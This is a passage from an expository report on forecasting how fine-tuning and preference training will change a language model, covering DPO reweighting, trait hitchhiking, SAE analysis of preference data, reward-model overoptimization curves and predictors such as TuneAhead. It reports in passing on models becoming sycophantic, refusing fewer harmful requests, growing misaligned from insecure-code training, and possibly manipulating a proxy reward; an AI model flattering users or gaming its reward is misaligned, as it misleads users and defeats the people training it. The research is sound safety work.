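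Sun and colleagues predicted how preference training would change a model's values, using only the dataset and the model from before that training. They gave each value its own vector. For every training pair, they took the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses and computed how far it pointed towards each value. They then averaged the results over the dataset to rank the predicted changes. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.741, where 1 means identical order.

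A longer version of the study compared three predictors, based on activations, gradients, and text embeddings, on several models and datasets. Text embeddings are lists of numbers from a separate model that represent what a text means. Most of the correlations were positive, but they varied widely, and the methods failed on some fine-tunes. Activations worked better for preference training, and embeddings for supervised fine-tuning. But on a dataset of buggy code, the embeddings failed because the prompts looked like harmless programming tasks, while the activations gave a moderate correlation. This is evidence that how the model represents its training data can matter as well as what the text says.

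Refusals complicate the result because, for some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the answers that favoured the value most were usually refusals. If a fine-tune makes a model refuse less, all these values fall together, and a method that detects only this change can get much of the ranking right. The researchers therefore wrote new questions that models were unlikely to refuse. The changes in values still followed the old pattern, though less closely, so a broader tendency towards caution may explain both. Persona vectors may have a similar problem, since *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found signs that they partly overlap with refusal behaviour.

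The predictors sometimes ranked values better than would be possible from knowing only about refusals. They could also predict whether refusals would rise or fall, which the refusal pattern alone doesn't show. But they predicted only the order of the changes, not their size. The predictions were almost the same for three datasets of bad advice, on finance, medicine and sport, and the resulting Llama models did have similar values. However, the predictions did not show that these models would be openly misaligned.

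The difference between two responses can be the wrong thing to measure. In one dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the prediction was that the model would become safer. It became less safe, and even the chosen responses were much less safe than what the model would have written itself.

### Preference training as reweighting

The mathematics of preference training helps to explain this failure. For a given prompt, let *π*₀(*y*) be the original model's probability of writing response *y*, and *r*(*y*) the reward for it. Training looks for new probabilities *π*(*y*) that earn a high reward without moving too far from the old ones, so it maximises

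Σ *π*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *β* Σ *π*(*y*) ln(*π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*))

The second sum, called the KL divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it moves away. The number *β* sets the penalty for moving. The best possible solution is

*π*\*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = *β* ln(*π*\*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) + *β* ln *Z*. Putting that into the quantity to be maximised leaves

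*β* ln *Z* − *β* Σ *π*(*y*) ln(*π*(*y*) / *π*\*(*y*))

The first term doesn't depend on *π*. The sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when *π* equals *π*\*, so any other *π* does worse.

The trained model is thus the old one with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by *β*. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its responses, and those responses get one point more reward than the rest. With *β* = 1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the rate becomes 23%. With *β* = 0.5 it becomes 45%, and with *β* = 0.1 it exceeds 99.9%. The reward alone determines the direction of the change, but its size also depends on the starting rate and *β*.

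DPO, the common form of preference training, uses the same formula without a separately specified reward. It treats *β* ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) as the reward and trains the model to give the chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one. *Z* is the same for both responses, so it cancels out. The comparison therefore doesn't directly constrain the probability of responses that are neither chosen nor rejected. In the harmlessness dataset, most of the model's own safe answers were in this group, and training could make them less likely while still making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

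The formula describes the ideal end point for a known reward. Real training stops earlier, uses a limited number of prompts, and changes weights that also affect the model's responses to every other prompt. A developer can use the formula to work out which responses a dataset favours, but not how broadly the model will generalise from it.

### Traits that rise with the reward

Reweighting also changes how often unrewarded traits appear. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and 30 of the correct ones use headings, compared with 10 of the wrong ones. Training that rewards only correctness multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.6 and of each wrong one by 0.4. The share of answers with headings rises from 40% to (30 × 1.6 + 10 × 0.4)/100 = 52%.

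Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the general rule. Let *s* measure a trait in each response, and let *ω* be the response's new probability divided by its old one. Since *ω* averages 1 over the old model's responses, the change in the average trait is

E[*ω s*] − E[*s*] = E[*ω s*] − E[*ω*] E[*s*] = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the trait gain probability. The same covariance appears in the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population.

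Soubki and colleagues tested the rule on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options, the model didn't learn to follow them. The rule's estimate of the final change was within 3.3 percentage points of the measured change in every condition.

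The equation can't predict these changes in advance, because calculating *ω* requires the model's probabilities after each update. The researchers describe it as a form of accounting. A second experiment came closer to a forecast. Before training a model on school maths, they measured how 15 features of its activations correlated with the reward. Features with a positive correlation generally became stronger during training, while those with a negative correlation generally became weaker. The initial correlation didn't predict how large the changes would be, and most of the features stopped changing after three to five of the 20 training steps.

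### Reading preference pairs concept by concept

A preference dataset also gives a clue to what a model will learn, because it shows which concepts are more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used these differences to predict the effects of DPO training on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs made for the Olmo models. They analysed the pairs with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, each meant to represent one recognisable concept.

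The researchers started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had completed supervised fine-tuning but not preference training.

1. Run the chosen and rejected response of every pair through the model, and record which SAE features are active in each.
2. Group features that tend to be active together. An SAE often splits one behaviour, such as refusing, into many narrow features.
3. Sort the pairs into subjects according to the features that appear in either response. This step ignores which response was chosen. Otherwise the sorting would already contain the answer.
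4. Within each pair, count a feature as +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Average these numbers over each group of features.
5. For each subject, subtract the average over all other subjects. Chosen responses may simply be longer and so activate more features everywhere.
6. Repeat the calculation on two halves of the data and keep the differences that have the same sign in both.

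Suppose refusal features are active only in the chosen response in 10% of pairs about fictional crimes, and only in the rejected response in 60%. The average is −0.5. If the average is +0.05 in the rest of the dataset, the difference is −0.55, and the method predicts that the model will learn to refuse requests about fictional crimes less often. A language model then describes each group in words, so that a developer can browse the predictions and the examples behind them.

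A second form of the method sorts the pairs by prompt instead, to find habits that the data rewards only in a particular context, such as praising the user in answers to one type of question.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO, collected its answers before and after training, and measured how much each group of features had changed. The *R*² between predicted and actual changes was 0.9 for the main form (a correlation of about 0.95) and 0.58 for the context-specific form (about 0.76). They attribute the lower figure to the rarity of some contexts, which often make up only about 0.1% of the data.

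These are strong results for a method that used no outcomes from the training run, but the test was easy in some ways. The prompts came from Dolci, so the model was answering questions it had trained on, and the figures don't show whether the predictions hold for the questions that users ask. The same SAE supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so a behaviour that it misses would be absent from both. The *R*² figures describe a single intervention, with one model and one dataset, however many groups of features the comparison covered. A high correlation also doesn't show that the predicted sizes are right.

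The prediction about refusals passed a harder test. The method indicated that parts of Dolci reward answering dangerous requests, especially when the user presents them as fiction. Using standard safety tests, which contain other prompts, Bhalla and colleagues confirmed that four models with 7 to 70 billion weights refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that Olmo's safety-related values fell during preference training.

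### Sycophancy about physics

Goodfire, the company behind this method, reports in its announcement *Predictive Data Debugging* that its researchers expected DPO on Dolci to make the model more sycophantic. General sycophancy tests showed almost no change. But in their context-specific analysis, the researchers had found a group of prompts with speculative or nonsensical ideas about physics, for which the chosen responses flattered the user. When they wrote new prompts of this kind, the model praised the user more after DPO, whereas before it had answered neutrally and factually.

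A general sycophancy test, which OpenAI lacked when it released its GPT-4o update, would still have missed this. The researchers knew which test to write because they had analysed the data. They also predicted from the data that the model would invent more web links when asked for help with sensitive topics, and would become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which a developer would be unlikely to think of testing for. But Bhalla and colleagues picked such cases because they were striking, so the cases don't show how often a predicted habit fails to appear.

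Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the method into Silico, its platform for developers. Ai2 (2026), the institute that published Dolci, described the work approvingly but didn't repeat the experiments. Outsiders could repeat them, since the preference pairs and the intermediate versions of Olmo are public. A more demanding test would record predictions for several new datasets before training, then measure the results on prompts from other sources.

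Another useful check would be to measure how much of the accuracy depends on the model's activations. For *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained small SAEs on text embeddings of the two responses in each pair. With only 32 features per dataset, they recovered on average 67% of a specialised model's advantage over chance in predicting which response people prefer. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. A developer could guess from that figure, without reading the model's activations, that training on these votes would weaken refusals. But the features were used to predict people's choices, not what a model would learn from them, and the buggy-code dataset shows that embeddings can miss important information.

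Reading all the data for the next stage of training may not be enough to predict what a model will learn. Bhalla and colleagues used a text search to remove the fan-fiction examples from the preference data, yet DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write fan fiction. They then found a much larger set of similar examples in the data used earlier for supervised fine-tuning. They think other preference pairs probably strengthened a habit the model already had. A developer would therefore need to examine the earlier training data too, which is impossible if the model's maker keeps it secret.

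## Can a fitted curve or a compact model predict an untested condition?

A developer can measure the results of a few conditions, fit a formula with two or three adjustable numbers to them, and use it to calculate a prediction for an untested condition. This approach is simpler than predicting from activations because it needs only those results, not access to the training data and the model's internals.

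A good fit is more informative when the formula has few adjustable numbers. If a developer has measured four fine-tunes, a formula with four adjustable numbers can usually pass through all four points whatever caused them, so the fit is no evidence for the formula. A formula with two adjustable numbers that matches all four points has at least passed a weak test. To predict an untested condition with it, the developer has to assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond the measured range and that the fitted numbers stay the same in the new condition. Lucas criticized economic forecasts for relying on the second assumption.

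### When more optimisation does harm

Reinforcement learning often relies on a reward model, which learns from people's choices between responses to predict which response they would prefer. The reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want, so training for higher scores from it can eventually make the responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for a formula that predicts when this happens.

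"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models were trained on those labels. A language model was then optimised against each proxy, and the results were scored with the gold model.

They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the weights. In both cases, Gao and colleagues measured how far the responses had moved from the original model's by the KL divergence, the quantity that preference training penalises. For best-of-*n* it follows directly from *n*:

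KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was approximately

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *α* reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and *β* how quickly the harm builds up. The gain peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), where the gain is *α*²/(4*β*). For reinforcement learning, it is at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1), where the gain is *βd*.

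The table uses the best-of-*n* formula with invented values, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

| Responses to choose from | KL | *d* | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true gain peaks at about 147 responses. Choosing from 60,000 is worse than choosing from 10, although the proxy score keeps rising.

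A developer could predict this peak from measurements taken before it. Dividing the gain by *d* leaves *α* − *βd*, a straight line in *d*, so exact measurements at 4 and 10 responses would be enough. But small measurement errors can change the prediction a lot. If the measured gain at 10 responses were 4% too high, the predicted peak would move from 147 responses to about 3,200.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000. The formula still worked, so this was a real advance prediction, though only for a stronger version of a familiar intervention. The formula also predicts only averages over many questions, and the answer to a single question can get worse as *n* grows. For example, when the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, one proxy gave its highest score to a sponge among 10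 answers, but to a tornado among 100.

The fitted numbers changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a developer could estimate the peak for a size nobody had tried. But numbers fitted for one method don't apply to the other. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further for the same benefit, and its curve had a different shape. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy.

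*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true score. The reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d*, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-*n*, did about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The data therefore couldn't be used to choose between these two for a longer extrapolation, where their predictions would diverge.

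How much optimisation a proxy can bear also depends on how much preference data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit for a simplified model in which true scores follow a normal distribution:

gain ≤ *σ* √(2 min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

*K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* the number of comparisons in the data, *σ* the spread of the true scores, and *p* the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data can limit the gain because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses, and the best of many random draws improves only slowly as more are added. Increasing *M* from a thousand to a million raises this limit by only 38% when *p* = 1. The theory therefore implies that *K* should increase only in line with the logarithm of *M*.

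In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the highest true gain closely followed √(ln *M*), with *R*² between 0.947 and 0.992. Plain ln *M* fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. These *R*² values measure how well the curves fit models that Aouad and colleagues had already measured. The experiments used no human judgements or actual reinforcement learning.

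### Forecasting the rest of a training run

A developer partway through an expensive reinforcement-learning run may want to know whether it is worth continuing. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the results so far:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*m*/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the pass rate after an amount of computing *C*, *R*₀ is the starting rate and *A* is the ceiling. The model has made half of its total gain when *C* reaches *m*, and *B* sets the curve's steepness. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems and regularly measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training.

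For their longest run, they fitted the curve to results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), then continued the run to 100,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645 for the pass rate, which levelled off at about 0.65. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they used a margin of error of 0.02. The choice of curve affected the ceiling much more. A power law, the usual choice for the first phase of training, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same results, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem.

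Doubling the compute was an easier test than it sounds. With the fitted values for this set-up (*m* = 10,909 and *B* = 1.70), the curve reaches 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Since the total gain can't exceed 0.645, the predicted improvement over that doubling was at most about 3 percentage points, and a prediction of no further change would also have come close.

Changing the training recipe can change the curve. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers raised the ceiling of a later recipe from 0.610 to 0.645, but also delayed the halfway point from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curves, the standard version would have made 70% of its gain after 4,000 GPU-hours and the long-answer version only 12%. A developer comparing early scores would therefore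 pick the version with the lower ceiling.

Some recipes also fail in ways that an S-shaped curve can't represent. A run based on DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers were reaching the length limit.

The effect of one change depended on which others were already in place. After Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a single recipe, removing the more precise arithmetic hardly affected the ceiling of the 8-billion-weight model, though it did hurt a larger model. Adding the original 9-point gain to a forecast for the combined recipe would therefore have been a serious mistake. OpenAI made a similar mistake with its GPT-4o update when it relied on good results for separate changes. The curve can forecast the rest of a run once the developer has completed the first part, but it can't forecast a new recipe before training begins.

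Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested such curves on subjects outside the training data. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which rises without limit, to the first 200 training steps. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

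The straight line and the S-shaped curve both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, with an average *R*² above 0.99, but their predictions then diverged. The maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Adding a fairly small amount of coding data changed which formula was better, and this was not apparent from the early fit.

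Predictions were reliable for maths tests but much less so for coding and planning. The same maths training moved the performance of Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many other tasks, so a curve fitted to one could predict the wrong direction for the other. The curves of Cheng and colleagues and of Khatri and colleagues all describe success at tasks, so they don't show whether harmful side effects of training follow an equally smooth path.

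### Carrying a technique over to stronger models

Fitting a curve normally requires training one family of models at several sizes, which few researchers can afford. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 public models from 21 families. Different families get different results from the same amount of computing, so they compared the models by their scores on standard benchmarks. Three combinations of these scores, roughly representing general ability, reasoning and programming, captured about 97% of the variation between models.

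Ruan and colleagues used these three numbers, *S*, to predict accuracy on another task:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *S* + *b*))

They predicted a technique's effect by fitting one curve to models using it and another to models without it, then taking the gap between the curves. Suppose, for simplicity, that *S* is a single number and the exponent *w* · *S* + *b* is *S* − 2 with the technique and *S*/2 − 3 without it. The technique then raises accuracy from 8% to 27% for a weak model with *S* = 1, and from 27% to 88% for a strong one with *S* = 4. Assuming that the strong model gains the same 19 points as the weak one would badly underestimate the effect.

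Ruan and colleagues tested whether fitted curves could predict how much two techniques that leave the weights unchanged would help models with school maths. In chain-of-thought prompting, worked examples in the prompt lead the model to reason step by step. In self-consistency, the model produces several such solutions and the most common answer is used. Curves fitted to 47 weaker models accurately predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. The benefit of chain-of-thought grew faster with ability than that of self-consistency. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in advance and later checked them on 20 newly released models. The formulas predicted well on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly.

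The predictor had been fitted to results from both techniques on weaker models, so only the stronger models were new. A developer with a third technique would first have to try it on a range of models, although 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47. The method also needs the stronger model's own benchmark scores, so it can't predict a technique's effect on a model that doesn't exist yet.

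### Predicting answers to new questions

Compact models can also describe a single AI model's behaviour across many questions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether one hidden number per case, *z*, could explain a model's answers to 16 different prompts. This number represents how strongly the model believes that something is true, for example that a patient has chronic kidney disease. The study used 500 cases about kidney disease, 500 from the party game Werewolf, in which players have to identify a hidden enemy, and 500 about the outcomes of social science experiments.

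Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. A decision prompt might tell the model to order a test if the probability of disease exceeds one third. Another might describe missing a sick patient as twice as bad as testing a healthy one, and a third might offer a bet at 2:1 odds. Someone who simply weighs the expected costs and benefits should act the same way in all three cases. Smolin and Wilder described the chance of a "yes" by

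logit(chance of yes) = *α* + *β* (logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*))

where *τ* is the threshold in the instructions and logit(*z*) is ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). Suppose *α* = 0, *β* = 2 and *z* = 0.6, so the odds of disease are 1.5. With a threshold of one third, whose odds are 0.5, the ratio is 3. Squaring it gives odds of 9 to 1, so the model says yes 90% of the time. With a threshold of 75% the same belief gives a yes only 20% of the time. One inferred number thus produces a prediction for every threshold.

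Smolin and Wilder first inferred *z* from a model's stated probabilities and used it to predict the model's decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the probabilities. For the most capable models, the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation. In a harder test, they fitted the formula to two of the three ways of framing a decision and two of the three subjects, then predicted answers in the third framing and the third subject. These predictions still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation for the best models, but were much worse for weaker ones. Weaker models often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they did an equivalent decision described in other terms.

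These results are strong evidence that a capable model's decisions are consistent with one another across framings. They don't show that this consistency would last through fine-tuning, which could change the model's beliefs, how it acts on them, or both. The beliefs varied even without fine-tuning. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, differences in the reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities they gave.

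Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, looked inside the model to predict whether its answers would be correct. In one of their five tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has to say whether an item's price lies between two amounts. Their most successful method worked in three steps:

1. Find the activations in which the model stores an intermediate result it needs, such as whether the price is above the lower amount.
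2. Give the model a new question and copy those activations.
3. Insert them while the model processes other questions that it answers correctly, and check whether its answers change as they should.

If they do, the model has probably worked out the intermediate result properly, and the method predicts a correct answer to the new question.

Huang and colleagues compared the causal method with a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. They scored both by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe did better on prices in the familiar format, scoring 0.955 against 0.907, so a test on that format alone would have favoured it. But when the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.627, while the causal method still reached 0.856.

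The causal method did best on eight of ten such changes to the inputs, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. However, a version that compared only the first few words of the answers scored just 0.624 on the new currency format, so the researchers had to specify which words counted as the answer. They also needed to know how the model solves the task, which they knew only in part for general knowledge questions. Fine-tuning could move or replace that mechanism, and someone would then have to find it again.

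### How new were the test conditions?

The table ranks these tests by how close they come to predicting an untried intervention, starting with the furthest away.

| Test | What the researchers held out | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Changed wording, languages and formats | The model and the task |
| Smolin and Wilder | Decision framings and subjects | The model |
| Khatri and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues | The rest of a training run | The starting model and the recipe |
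| Gao and colleagues | Much stronger best-of-*n* selection | The method, the language model and the proxies |
| Ruan and colleagues | Stronger models | The techniques |

None of these tests held out a new kind of intervention. When researchers switched from best-of-*n* to reinforcement learning or altered a training recipe, they had to fit new numbers and sometimes a new formula. A compact model is more likely to predict the effect of a new part when the developer knows what that part does, as with an added review step that two measurable rates can describe. For a new recipe, a researcher would have to predict the fitted numbers themselves. Khatri and colleagues list ceilings for ten curves from their larger runs, ranging from 0.585 to 0.710, and a researcher could try to predict each ceiling from a description of the run's set-up and the results of the other runs.

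## Can records of past training runs predict the next one?

A developer who has completed hundreds of fine-tunes can put them in a table where each row describes one run's training data and settings and gives its result, such as the finished model's score on a test. A predictor fitted to this table can then estimate the result of a new run before training starts. The predictor can learn only from differences between the runs in the table, so its accuracy on held-out rows means little without knowing how similar those rows are to the ones used to fit it.

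### A table of 1,300 fine-tunes

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) built such a table from more than 1,300 fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all using low-rank adapters. Their predictor, also called TuneAhead, uses 24 numbers for each run. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, its share of near-duplicates and how low a probability the original model assigns to the text. The other ten, such as how much the loss fluctuates, come from a trial run of 100 training steps. A series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, uses these numbers to predict the score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge.

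On 370 held-out runs, the root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of the predictions were within 3 points of the actual score.

| Predictor | Error (points) | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| TuneAhead | 1.47 | 95.1% |
| Scores of much smaller models (ProxyLM) | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| Trial run only | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| Dataset description only | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| Extending the trial run's loss in a straight line | 7.43 | 32.8% |

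The reported figures imply that the actual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, so always predicting the average would have been far less accurate than TuneAhead. Some details of the test are unclear. TuneAhead's predictions came within 2 points in 82.5% of cases, but no whole number of runs out of 370 gives that percentage. All the published percentages fit a test set of 268 runs. The learning rates in two parts of the appendix also differ tenfold.

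The held-out runs may not have differed much from the runs in the calibration data. Luo and colleagues made their datasets from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly, by taking subsets, selecting subjects, adding wrong labels or having a language model write similar examples. They then chose the test runs at random and don't describe any rule for keeping variants of one source on the same side of the split. A test run could therefore share most of its examples with a calibration run, or use the same dataset with a different batch size. Testing how well TuneAhead handles data from a new source would require holding out every run derived from Alpaca, then every run derived from Dolly, and so on. With so many near-copies among the runs, the result of the most similar past run might also be a good prediction, but the study doesn't include that baseline.

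The predictor wasn't tested on a new model either. Luo and colleagues fitted separate predictors for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-0.5B, using 400 and 450 runs respectively, and the errors rose to 5.02 and 3.75 points. They conclude that other developers can reuse the method, but a very different model may need its own set of past runs.

TuneAhead can still save a developer a lot of computing. If success means an MMLU score above 55%, fully training only the runs it predicts will succeed would save 58.4% of the computing and keep 94.5% of the successful runs. It is worse at identifying exceptional runs. Only 2.9% of the test runs scored above 70%, but TuneAhead selected 8.8%, and about 72% of those it selected did not score that high.

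### What a trial run can reveal

A longer trial run can remove some of the uncertainty about a fine-tune's result, but not all of it. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, separate the two parts. Let *R* be the final score, *I*ₖ what a predictor knows after *k* training steps, and *I*∞ what it would know after observing the whole run. The expected squared error of the best possible predictor is

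E[Var(*R* | *I*∞)] + E[Var(*R* | *I*ₖ) − Var(*R* | *I*∞)]

The first term is a minimum that no trial run can lower. The second term shrinks as the trial gets longer but, under certain assumptions about how training converges, eventually does so no faster than *K*/*k*^*α*, where *K* and *α* depend on the task and the training method.

Suppose the floor is 4 squared points, *K* is 1,200 and *α* is 1. After 100 steps the squared error is 4 + 12 = 16, so the typical error is 4 points. After 240 steps the squared error is 4 + 5 = 9, and the typical error is 3 points. The typical error can never fall below 2 points. Each further step reduces the squared error by about 1,200/*k*², so a developer who wants each step to remove at least 0.03 squared points would stop at 200 steps.

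By Luo, Wang and Tang's definition, the floor contains only what remains unknown after someone has observed the entire run. That person could test the finished model, so the floor should be little more than measurement noise. Luo, Wang and Tang partly attribute the floor to a poor match between data and model, but a poor match can make a low score very predictable.

Luo, Wang and Tang estimated how quickly uncertainty falls by repeating each task 1,500 times at each trial length with different random choices. A very short trial was enough for classifying film reviews. School maths needed a much longer one, and tasks with noisy labels gained little from any trial. However, they sorted the tasks into these groups after seeing the results, and they adjusted the uncertainty curves to prevent them from ever rising. The experiments don't show whether a developer could tell in advance which group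 a new task belongs to.

In TuneAhead, adding the 100-step trial to the dataset description removed 82% of the squared error, and another 100 steps made almost no difference. The remaining error may still be reducible, because a real predictor also makes mistakes when it was trained on too few runs or the wrong kind. The formula has no term for those mistakes, which could be the largest source of error with a new kind of training data.

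### Letting a language model read the records

TuneAhead describes every run with the same 24 numbers, so it can't directly represent a change such as a new training objective. A language model can read a description of the change instead. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues collected 2,653 records of experiments in nine settings, covering initial training, later training and the running of finished models. Each record contains the starting point, the change to the code or settings, and the measured gain. Given past records in its prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 predicted the gains from changes it had not seen, without extra training for the task.

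The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains. Each column averages five settings, but the settings mostly differ between columns, so the useful comparisons are within a column.

| Predictor | Records from the same setting | Records from other settings only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Most similar past records | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Linear formula fitted to the records | 0.60 | 0.25 |
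| Claude with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Looking up similar records worked moderately well in a familiar setting and badly in a new one. One new setting was Nanochat, a small language model whose recipe already included Muon, a method for turning gradients into weight changes. Switching to Muon-like methods had mostly helped elsewhere, so the prediction based on the most similar records was that a variant of Muon would improve the result by 0.018. It actually made the result worse by 0.036. Without records, Claude predicted that it would be worse by 0.035, presumably because it took Nanochat's existing recipe into account.

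Wang and colleagues guarded against near-copies better than the TuneAhead study did. For the tests in new settings, they removed each held-out change and its near-copies from the records. But all five settings involve the first phase of training small models, with roughly 100 to 190 million weights. In two of the five, the 95% interval for the improvement from adding records includes zero.

Two settings in the first column come closer to ordinary fine-tuning. For a Qwen model learning maths, records reduced Claude's average prediction error from 1.58 to 0.91 percentage points. Repeating the reference run gave a standard deviation of 0.59 points, so some of the remaining error is due to chance. For a model learning to code by reinforcement learning, the average error fell from 5.98 to 4.17 points with only 34 records.

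Good records mattered more than the choice of language model. Wang and colleagues compared 13 models in one setting, and the weakest model with records scored slightly higher (0.64) than the strongest without them (0.62). Predictions for 16 proposed changes cost about $6.30, compared with roughly $127 for a typical experiment. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep records of failed experiments too.

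### Task scores and unintended behaviour

Both studies predicted results that developers were trying to improve. Predicting unintended behaviour is harder, partly because someone must have measured it in the past runs. If a table contains only knowledge scores, a predictor fitted to it can't learn which fine-tunes make a model flatter its users. Developers can add missing measurements later if they keep the finished models. Luo and colleagues did this by testing all their fine-tuned models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. Their method predicted those scores with an error of 2.17 points.

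Harmful effects may also be rare among past runs. Suppose that 13 of 1,300 fine-tunes raise the rate of harmful answers from zero to 20%, and the others leave it at zero. Always predicting zero would give a root-mean-square error of only 2 percentage points and be within 3 points in 99% of cases, but it would miss every harmful fine-tune. A developer would need to report the errors for those 13 separately.

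A short trial may not help much to predict misalignment, because in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, misalignment tended to appear only after models had learnt most of the coding task. Until then, measurements of how smoothly a model is learning its task could look normal. Luo and colleagues themselves warn against using TuneAhead as a safety filter.

Damage to other abilities is unintended, but it is easier to predict because developers know which tests to run. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, without using any past runs, which subjects a fine-tune would affect most. They put examples from the training data in the model's prompt, a technique known as in-context learning, and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features of the activations changed.

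1. Give the original model maths questions with and without worked maths solutions in the prompt, and find the 100 features that change most.
2. Give it questions from another subject, such as engineering, with and without worked examples from that subject.
3. Calculate how much the 100 features change in the second step. If *h* is a feature's activation without the examples and *h*′ its activation with them, the subject's transferability score is the sum of (*h*′ − *h*)² over the 100 features, averaged over the questions.

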